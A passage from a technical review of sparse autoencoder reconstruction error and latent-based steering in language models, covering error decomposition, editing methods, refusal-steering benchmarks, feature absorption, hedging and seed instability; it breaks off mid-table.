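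They tested the three-way division on data where they knew the answer. They used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, since these are sparse sums of known directions. They then added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, or to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error. But when they built the artificial activations from random directions, the method failed even without noise. It therefore depends on real features being arranged much like an SAE's latents, which is hard to verify.

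### How different are the two parts?

The division is useful only if the predictable and unpredictable parts differ. Engels and colleagues tested this in several ways and found fairly small differences.

They chose a Gemma 2 9B SAE whose error had linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, then trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part. In an automated interpretability test of 1,000 latents from each SAE, using Llama 3.1 70B, latents from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher. Both results suggest that the linear part contains more features of the kind SAEs can learn. But an SAE trained only on the linear part still left more than half of it unexplained, so that part can't consist only of features that an SAE would easily learn if it had more latents.

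The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error. By the reasoning in the example of two missing features, this suggests that the nonlinear error is less like a sum of separate features than the linear error is.

Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction restored the model's lost prediction performance roughly in proportion to the size of that part, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. SAE users therefore can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise.

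Researchers also tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. The first kept the SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a good set of latents for each token. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear FVU barely changed. This result fits poorly with the idea that the nonlinear part comes from mistakes about known features. If that idea is right, most of the mistakes must lie in the learned directions rather than in the encoder's choice of latents. The second predicted the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. Each component accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, so the other SAEs capture a little of what the layer 20 SAE misses.

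### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so errors building up across a passage were not the only cause. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological" because they seemed to fall in directions to which the model's predictions were especially sensitive.

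Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the directions the model uses. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this point. It reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to a push towards an activation it has really produced than to a push in a random direction.

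For a better baseline, Lee and Heimersheim took the difference between two real activations and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. If activations are sums of features, so is this difference:

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big]\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is the activation being altered. An earlier baseline moved the original activation towards another real one, which also subtracts part of the original. The new experiments showed that this subtraction does extra damage.

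The new baseline closed most of the gap. At layer 6, SAEs with different L0 values changed the predictions about as much as the baseline did, though the match was less close at some other layers. SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as a mixture of real features of the same size. This makes them easier to explain, but they still do considerably more damage than random noise, and giving a model a reconstruction is roughly like partly shuffling its features. This evidence comes from a single small model.

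The harm also depends on what the SAE learned to preserve. Lee and Heimersheim examined *end-to-end SAEs*, which learn to preserve the model's predictions and are under less pressure to match the activation. Their errors are large, but moving an activation in the direction of the error had little effect on the predictions until the distance reached about 50, when they began to change sharply. For comparison, two real activations at the same layer were about 82 apart on average.

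A 2026 experiment by Gurnee and other researchers, described by Shi and colleagues, suggests that a small part of an activation can strongly affect a model's output. The researchers split vectors for various concepts into a part to which the output was sensitive and a remainder. The sensitive part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's sensitive part put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The experiment didn't test whether SAEs reconstruct the sensitive part, so it shows what a small reconstruction error could do, not what SAE errors typically do.

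### Training an SAE on one kind of text

If much of the error consists of missing features, an SAE might do better with a narrower range of text to cover. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text, and recovered more of the model's loss. They were trained on only 49 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope.

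Their latents were also more specific, including ones for taste sensations and for infectious mononucleosis. Gemma Scope's latents for the same subject included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Descriptions of both kinds could be accurate, but the general latents would be of little use to someone who wanted to change how a model discusses a diagnosis.

The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict from the activation, as expected if the extra capacity had gone to missing linear features. More surprisingly, O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU than for Gemma Scope. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, so the nonlinear part had grown in absolute terms as well as relative to the total error. For example, a hypothetical general SAE with an FVU of 0.30, 60% of it predictable, has a nonlinear FVU of 0.12. A hypothetical medical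 SAE with an FVU of 0.16, 10% of it predictable, has a nonlinear FVU of 0.144. Specialised training appears to remove the error that more latents can fix, but not the error that produces the apparent floor.

SAEs can also leave more unreconstructed when the text is unlike their training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs activate more latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), SAEs trained on web pages left recognisable structure in the error when they processed code. The clearest cases involved latents that responded to formatting or byte-level details in web text, but to whitespace in code.

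The same paper derives which features an optimal SAE can leave in the error. Training settles only when no small change in a latent's activity would reduce the reconstruction error by more than it raises the sparsity penalty. A feature can stay out of the dictionary if it still varies widely on the tokens where any given latent is off, but not if it occurs only when an existing latent is active. For example, if "labrador" is never active without "dog", an SAE with a latent for dogs has to mix some of the labrador direction into it, even if the two directions are at right angles in the model. This mixing lowers the error but makes the latent's direction less accurate, so steering with it would push the model towards labradors as well as dogs.

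### Signals that are active most of the time

An SAE's sparsity penalty works against representing signals that are present on most tokens, so such signals may make up some of the error. One candidate is the dominant direction that massive activations create, but Delisle and Tan found that it accounts for less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error. They also trained SAEs on activations with that direction removed and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 1% to 5% in the other models they tested. Handling one dense direction separately therefore leaves most of the error in place.

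There is better evidence that models have other dense signals. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of as many ordinary latents, dense ones appeared as before. This suggests that the dense signals are in the model itself.

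Many dense latents came in pairs with almost opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others were linked to the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction.

A third group seemed to stand for different ideas in different texts. In one passage, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along the most effective pairs, the output moved towards whichever idea the pair had tracked in that passage. A language model judging the results failed to match the output to either idea in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from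 other passages. A latent like this affects the model, but a user could not predict the effect from a fixed label.

These latents are part of the reconstruction, so they are only indirect evidence about the error. They show that dense signals exist, and a strong sparsity constraint favors leaving some of them out. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 SAEs began to learn many dense latents when 256 or more latents could be active per token. But at 512, the SAEs behaved more like a method that simply picks the directions of greatest variance, and their latents seemed less interpretable.

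### Curved and multidimensional features

Each latent has one direction, but some properties may need several. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for properties such as colours, temperatures, ages and days of the week. The days lay in order around a loop.

A curve can produce reconstruction error. Suppose a model represents hue as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every hue exactly, but most hues need two of them at once. An SAE limited to one latent per hue has to spread its directions around the circle, which leaves some error for hues that fall between them. With seven evenly spaced directions, the error is about 6% of the variance. With 28, it is about 0.4%, but one continuous property is now split into 28 separate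 latents. Because the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, a curve doesn't by itself create a permanent floor on the error, as Shi and colleagues also point out.

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether SAEs capture curves compactly, using SAEs of five designs that all explained more than 85% of the variance. If an SAE captured a curve compactly, a few latents would be enough to reconstruct it. Instead, accuracy kept improving as they added latents, well past the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Different latents covered overlapping stretches of the curve, a pattern they call *dilution*. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the decade, while others responded to the final digit and so were active once every ten years. An SAE can therefore have a low reconstruction error even when no latent, or small group of latents, represents the property as a whole.

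The interpretation of these curves is not settled. Shi and colleagues cite a competing account in which a model compresses twelve one-dimensional features, one for each month, and they form a circle because neighbouring months are correlated. If so, a separate latent for each month would be the right description.

This difference matters for steering. In the hue example, moving an activation from the rightmost point of the circle to the top requires increasing its upward component and removing its rightward one. Adding only an upward component of twice the circle's radius leaves the activation more than twice its normal distance from the centre and only about two thirds of the way round to the top. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering with single latents is often unreliable. When they moved activations between the average positions for neighbouring values, such as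 Wednesday and Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

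## Does reconstruction error harm the steered model's output?

Reconstruction error harms the output when later layers receive an edited reconstruction instead of the original activation. It does no direct harm when the steering method adds the error back or adds a decoder direction to the original activation. Steered models can still lose general ability in these two cases, and the evidence suggests that the choice of latent and the steering strength cause this loss.

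### Three ways to edit an activation

Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error, and suppose we want to clamp latent $f$, whose current value is $z_f$, to a new value $a$. This edit changes the decoder's output by $(a - z_f)\,d_f$. If the next layer receives that output, it gets

$$x' = \hat{x} + (a - z_f)\,d_f = x - e + (a - z_f)\,d_f$$

Later layers then lose $e$ on every token, even on tokens where $z_f$ already equals $a$ and the edit does nothing. The alternative is to compute $e$ before the edit and add it back afterwards:

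$$x' = \hat{x} + (a - z_f)\,d_f + e = x + (a - z_f)\,d_f$$

The error cancels exactly, however large it was. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp latents in this way, following Templeton and colleagues.

Adding a decoder direction gives $x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$, which is the same edit as clamping when $\alpha = a - z_f$. Addition uses the same $\alpha$ on every token, whereas the change from clamping depends on the latent's current value. Clamping adds more of the direction on tokens where the latent is off, and subtracts the direction on tokens where the latent is already above $a$. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition to avoid this subtraction.

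In a small example, the activation is $x = (3, 4)$, and the SAE has no offset and two latents that point along the two axes. The latents have values 2.5 and 3.5, so the reconstruction is $(2.5, 3.5)$ and the error is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Clamping the first latent to 6 raises it by 3.5.

| Method | What later layers receive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the edited reconstruction | $x - e + (a - z_f)\,d_f$ | (6, 3.5) |
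| Clamp and add the error back | $x + (a - z_f)\,d_f$ | (6.5, 4) |
| Add the direction with $\alpha = 3.5$ | $x + \alpha\, d_f$ | (6.5, 4) |

Passing on the reconstruction changes the second coordinate, which the edit did not target, from 4 to 3.5. The other two methods leave it at 4, but the SAE's quality still affects both, because $d_f$ sets the direction of the edit and, in clamping, $z_f$ sets its size.

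### What the restored error can still carry

The error can contain part of the concept that the edit is meant to control. In the example, the activation has a strength of 3 along the first axis, but the latent's value is 2.5, so the error contains the other 0.5. Clamping the latent to 6 and adding the error back therefore gives 6.5, a small overshoot.

This matters more when the aim is to remove a concept. Clamping the first latent to zero and restoring the error gives $(0.5, 4)$, which leaves a sixth of the concept in place. If the latent had failed to activate, clamping it to zero would have changed nothing, and the whole concept would have remained in the error or in other latents. Leaving out the error would remove the part of the concept left there, but also everything else the SAE had missed.

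A negative clamp value can compensate. Clamping to −0.5 gives exactly $(0, 4)$ here, but the right value differs from token to token. Ignoring the latent's value and subtracting everything along its direction, $x - (x \cdot d_f)\,d_f$ for a direction of length 1, also gives $(0, 4)$. In a real model, though, this would remove part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with $d_f$.

### When the error comes back in

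The cancellation depends on editing only chosen latents. If a method strengthens every active latent in proportion to its value, it adds a scaled copy of the reconstruction, and the error returns with it. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, worked this out for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Their method multiplies all the active latents by a constant, adds the resulting change to the original activation and restores the activation's original length. Before that last step, the result is

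$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}) - \alpha\, e$$

where $\alpha$ is now the overall strength of the amplification. The first addition exaggerates whatever makes the image differ from the average image. The last term is unwanted, and its length follows from the FVU of that one image:

$$\|\alpha\, e\| = \alpha\,\sqrt{\text{FVU}(x)}\;\|x - \bar{x}\|$$

With an FVU of 0.25 and $\alpha = 0.4$, the length of the unwanted term is a fifth of the distance between the activation and the average. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction would introduce an error half that distance in length.

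The accuracy results are consistent with the algebra. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, one version of unmodified CLIP classified 56.6% of images correctly. Three variants that used reconstructions scored between 30.6% and 39.5%, while steering the original activation scored 58.1%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, another image set, where one reconstruction variant did slightly better than unmodified CLIP.

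As a safeguard, Chatzoudis and colleagues also propose using ordinary CLIP without steering when an image's FVU is too high. The formula doesn't apply to a language model steered along a single latent, because that edit has no error term. A high FVU could still be a useful warning there, since it means the SAE represents the token poorly and the value of $z_f$ may be wrong.

### Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini

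In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They then asked the model for a guide to making a Molotov cocktail and found 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each of these to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose latent 22373, which increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most. In these experiments, they added the SAE's reconstruction error back.

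The table shows the results at two clamp values. WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many written to trick a model into complying. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Measure | Original model | SAE inserted, no steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
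| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | – | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | – | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 66.5% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 66.3% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 85.7% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering also helped in longer conversations where an attacker gradually worked towards a harmful request. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the original model and 33% of the time with the latent set to 12.

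It is unsurprising that the steered model refuses more safe prompts, but its lower benchmark accuracy is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was attempting the questions and getting more of them wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C much more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every broad subject area, including mathematics, where the questions gave no reason to refuse.

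### Is the error, the latent or the strength responsible?

Reconstruction error can't account for the fall. It cancels in the steered model, and inserting the SAE without steering lowered the MMLU score by only 2.3 points and slightly raised the other two scores. These small differences suggest that O'Brien and colleagues passed on the reconstruction alone in that control, since adding the error back would have restored the original activations exactly. Even the uncorrected error therefore did little damage to these benchmarks. The damage might be greater with other SAEs, since this one came from the layer with by far the lowest reconstruction loss of those they tried.

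Turning up a latent for Western philosophy also reduced benchmark accuracy, in some cases by more than the refusal latent did, so the concept of refusal isn't the cause of the drop either. With the philosophy latent turned up, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two latents and a range of clamp values. Their results let readers compare latents that produced the same increase in refusals.

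| Latent in Llama 3.1 8B | Clamp value | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 28305 | 1.5 | 72.8% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 28305 | 2.0 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 28305 | 3.0 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 22992 | 2.5 | 76.5% | 62.0% | 38.9% |

At a 76.5% refusal rate, steering with latent 28305 lowered the GSM8K score by about 2 points, while latent 22992 lowered it by 40. Steering strength matters as much as the choice of latent. Raising the strength of latent 28305 from 2 to 3 increased refusals by fewer than 6 points and almost eliminated the model's ability to solve the mathematics problems. GSM8K scores may be especially sensitive to steering because the problems require several written steps, and one wrong step is enough to make the answer wrong.

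Weaker steering sometimes worked with little harm to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini to 4 and tested the model on prompts with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to make a model comply. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. However, the attackers had optimised the suffixes against the unsteered model, so someone who knew about the steering might do better. Against another attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, clamping one of these latents to 4 only reduced the success rate from 91% to 87%. Clamping it to 12 reduced the rate to 10% but severely harmed general ability.

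### Choosing the strength

One likely reason that strong steering is harmful is that most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Suppose the steering vector is at right angles to the activation and $r$ times as long. The rescaling then multiplies everything that was originally in the activation by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

The original content keeps 89% of its strength at $r = 0.5$ but only 32% at $r = 3$, where later layers receive a much weaker representation of the text. O'Brien and colleagues do not determine the mechanism, and interference between the steered direction and other features could also contribute.

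One attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude used an Eiffel Tower latent at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Activations at that layer had a typical length of about 15, and the latent's highest recorded value was 4.77. A language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which a single low grade lowers more than it lowers an ordinary mean. For example, grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1, while their ordinary mean is 1.5.

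Steering worked best at a strength of roughly half the typical length of the activation, or about twice the latent's highest recorded value. Weaker steering left the replies almost unchanged, and much stronger steering produced strings of the letter E. Templeton and colleagues used ten times the highest value for the bridge. The same multiple here would have made the steering vector more than three times as long as the activation.

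Even within the useful range, no single strength suited every prompt. At strength 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but its ideas for starting a business showed no obvious effect. At 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but its answer about who it was became gibberish. Clamping produced more mentions of the tower than addition did, without reducing fluency. Less random sampling and a penalty on repeated words made the replies more fluent, so some of the apparent damage depended on how text was sampled from the model.

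The best steering strength also varies between latents. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 clamp values, from 100 to 575, for each latent they tested in Gemma 2 9B. They chose the best value for each latent on some prompts and scored it on others. Earlier tests on the same benchmark had applied one value to every latent, which can make a good latent look useless or destructive if the value doesn't suit it.

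Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tries to limit the damage when building a steering vector from several latents. The method describes a set of texts by how often each latent is active in it. If a latent is active with probability $p$ in one set and $q$ in another, the difference between the sets on that latent is

$$H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

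The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probabilities is zero when they match and about 0.10 when they are 10% and 50%. The method chooses latents that are predicted to reduce the total divergence from examples of the target behaviour. It rejects any latent that would move the model further than a hand-set limit from a reference set of ordinary text.

Morise used this method to make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B ask particular kinds of question, such as those about causes, evidence or alternatives. On Llama, stronger steering produced more questions of the intended kind. Fluency at first stayed high for five of the seven kinds, but fell at large strengths for all of them. It fell sooner for questions about causes and evidence. Limiting the divergence therefore didn't remove the need to choose a strength for each behaviour. The tests measured fluency and format, so they don't show whether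 the models kept their knowledge or ability to reason.

### Predicting side effects in advance

Because latents with similar labels can have such different costs, it would be useful to identify the harmful ones without testing each of them on benchmarks. Duan tried to predict side effects from measurements that don't require steering. The idea is that, for a small push, the change in the value $u_j$ of a latent in a later layer is approximately

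$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j(x) \cdot d_f$$

Here $\nabla u_j(x)$ is the direction in which changing the activation raises $u_j$ fastest. A decoder direction that overlaps with many such directions will disturb many later latents. Duan therefore measured how close each decoder direction was to its neighbours, which latents tended to be active together, and how strongly each direction would affect the model's output scores if it acted on them directly.

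Duan tested 300 latents in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The test added each latent's direction at the last token of many passages and measured *stability* and *collateral spread*. Stability is high when adding the direction changes the output scores similarly across passages. Collateral spread is the number of later latents that change by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

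Duan then used the predictions to pick new groups of latents and tested them on new passages. In GPT-2 small, the groups predicted to do best had higher stability than those predicted to do worst (0.61 against 0.54) and less collateral spread (3.5 against 4.0). Only stability was reliably better in Pythia-70M, and only collateral spread was reliably better in Llama 3.1 8B (0.21 against 0.28). In Gemma 2 2B, collateral spread was slightly better and stability was no better.

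The most informative measurement also differed between models, so a rule learned on one can't simply be applied to another. The main tests used a single steering strength, and when Duan doubled it in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread weakened. Duan also counted changes in latents, not wrong answers. The method can help narrow a list of candidates, but it hasn't been shown to predict a loss like the one in Phi-3 Mini.

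### Training SAEs so that their errors do less harm

For methods that do pass on the reconstruction, such as those that insert an SAE to study how its latents interact, it helps to move the error into directions that matter less to the model. Standard training can't do this directly because it treats equal distances in all directions as equally bad. End-to-end SAEs, the kind that Lee and Heimersheim examined, learn from the model's predictions instead. In the notation of *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), their loss is

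$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the reconstruction. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that these SAEs needed fewer active latents per token, and fewer latents overall, to preserve a given level of performance.

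SAEs trained to preserve the language model's output can have large reconstruction errors, because different activations can lead to the same output. Training them also takes a lot of compute, because each step runs the language model with and without the SAE and then calculates gradients through the language model.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a faster way to get most of the benefit of end-to-end training. The method trains an SAE on squared error, then on both squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the added loss by 20% to 50% on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, but did worse when only 20 latents could be active per token.

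McDougall and colleagues used a version of this method for the few Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that they fine-tuned on predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

The two errors can differ in size by a factor of hundreds, so $\alpha$ rescales the KL divergence to match the squared error. If the squared error is 10 and the KL divergence is 0.1, $\alpha$ is about 100 and both terms equal 10. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it calculates gradients, so the KL term still has an effect. The researcher sets the balance with $\beta$, where 0 gives ordinary training and 1 gives the two terms equal weight, as in Karvonen's method.

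It is less clear that this fine-tuning improves steering. When the error cancels, fine-tuning can help only by giving latents better directions or more accurate values. In Karvonen's SAEBench tests, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on RAVEL, which tests changing single facts, but got worse on Spurious Correlation Removal, a measure that Chanin considers unreliable. *ScopeSAE* describes a variant that fine-tunes only the decoder. This doesn't change which latents are active for a given activation, but it can change the vectors that steering would add, so labels based on when a latent is active could describe its effect less accurately.

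Another approach adapts the language model to the SAE. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) adds a small trainable correction to the model's weights, which can train later layers to work with imperfect reconstructions. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Adaptation also changes the model being steered, so any change in behaviour could come partly from the new weights.

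Karvonen also found that combining these methods added little benefit. A rank-2 LoRA adapter, which is a very small correction to the SAE, achieved more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. This suggests that ordinary training leaves one simple kind of harmful error that several methods can fix, and that the rest is harder to remove.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) aims to protect the information that can be read from an activation. "Decoder" here means a linear formula that predicts some property from the activation, not the SAE's decoder. Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 but preserve different properties, for example if one is wrong only in the first coordinate and the other is wrong by the same amount only in the second. Deshpande's method fits linear formulas to the original activations and to the reconstructions, then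 penalises both squared error and differences between the two sets of predictions.

In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2 small, this reduced the differences by 10.6% to 11.4% with almost no change in reconstruction error. The SAEs preserved the model's predictions on ordinary text about as well as standard ones, but did worse on a task that requires the model to complete a sentence with the correct person's name. The method fits new formulas to the reconstructions, whereas the model's later layers have fixed weights and can't adjust. If every reconstruction were rotated in the same way, a new formula could still use all the information, but the later layers would process it incorrectly.

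## Which behaviours have no usable direction in the dictionary?

A behaviour is least likely to have its own latent if it is rare in the SAE's training text, or if producing it means strengthening some features and weakening others. The model may still be able to produce the behaviour, and a combination of several decoder directions may steer towards it. That combination is hard to find because dictionaries often split one concept across several latents or mix several concepts in a single latent.

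### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and each explained at least 65% of the variance. The wider SAEs had a larger share of dead latents, so the number of working latents grew more slowly than the width.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

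To find out which concepts had their own latent, the researchers gave the model prompts that mentioned a concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether any description was specific to that concept. The researchers then compared the results with how often the concept appeared in text like the SAE's training data, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

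A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest SAE, that is roughly one mention in every 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance.

The SAE's training text closely resembled Claude's, so the result can't distinguish concepts that were rare in one from concepts that were rare in the other. It also covers only things with one-word names. A disposition such as deference has no single word to search for, so the rule can't directly predict whether it has a latent.

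A reconstruction can preserve information about a concept even if no latent is dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. But steering with only the first might produce Chicago, and steering with only the second might produce Buffalo.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

The Claude SAEs show feature splitting. The narrowest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the widest had eleven that were more specific. Turning up one of the eleven would probably push the model towards one aspect of the city rather than the city as a whole.

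Absorption, which SAEBench tests for, causes a general latent to stay inactive on some inputs that fit its concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction contained a small component meaning "starts with S". This component had about a fifth of the general latent's alignment with the concept, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much as the general latent would. After they removed this component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on how the model spelled the word.

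The pressure for sparsity causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1, at right angles, and both are present at strength 1 on the word "short". With one latent for each feature, the SAE needs two active latents, and the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the second latent points along $f_1 + f_2$, it can reconstruct the word's activation perfectly by itself, and the penalty falls to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

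In this example, the general latent still has the right decoder direction, so adding it pushes the model towards S words. Removing the concept is harder, because clamping the general latent to zero does nothing on "short", where it was already off. Suppressing a behaviour this way could miss the cases that more specific latents had absorbed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

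Narrower dictionaries have a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls *hedging*. If an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of one feature into the latent for the other. The dog latent described earlier, which includes some of the labrador direction, is an example.

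They demonstrated this with an SAE that had a single latent and two features at right angles, each of strength 1. Feature $f_1$ was present on 25% of inputs, and feature $f_2$ was present on a fifth of those inputs and no others. In a simple SAE with no offsets and the same vector in its encoder and decoder, a latent pointing along $f_1$ has an average squared error of 0.05. Pointing it along $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$ reduces the error to about 0.038. The latent they trained was a similar mixture, with about a quarter as much $f_2$ as $f_1$.

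Steering with a latent that combines two features pushes the model towards both. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one instead includes a negative amount of the other, so steering towards the first pushes the model away from the second.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents and continuing training. If the old latents had been mixing in features that now had their own latents, the old decoder directions should have shifted along the new ones. They shifted more than chance would explain, especially in narrow dictionaries, and some shift remained even with 65,536 latents. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but show more hedging, because their inner dictionaries are narrow.

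### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a setting called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

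Two TopK SAEs for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, had 42% of their latents in common. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, had 30% in common. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A direction linked to a behaviour might therefore appear in one SAE but not in another that differs only in its seed. Comparing SAEs within the first Gemma Scope collection won't reveal this, because Google DeepMind used the same seed for all of them.

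In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between SAEs in GPT-2, but with a looser test that compared only decoder directions. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, and on average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. They also compared several designs. In the table, a latent is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

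| SAE design | L0 | FVU | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 17% | 81% | 0.3% |
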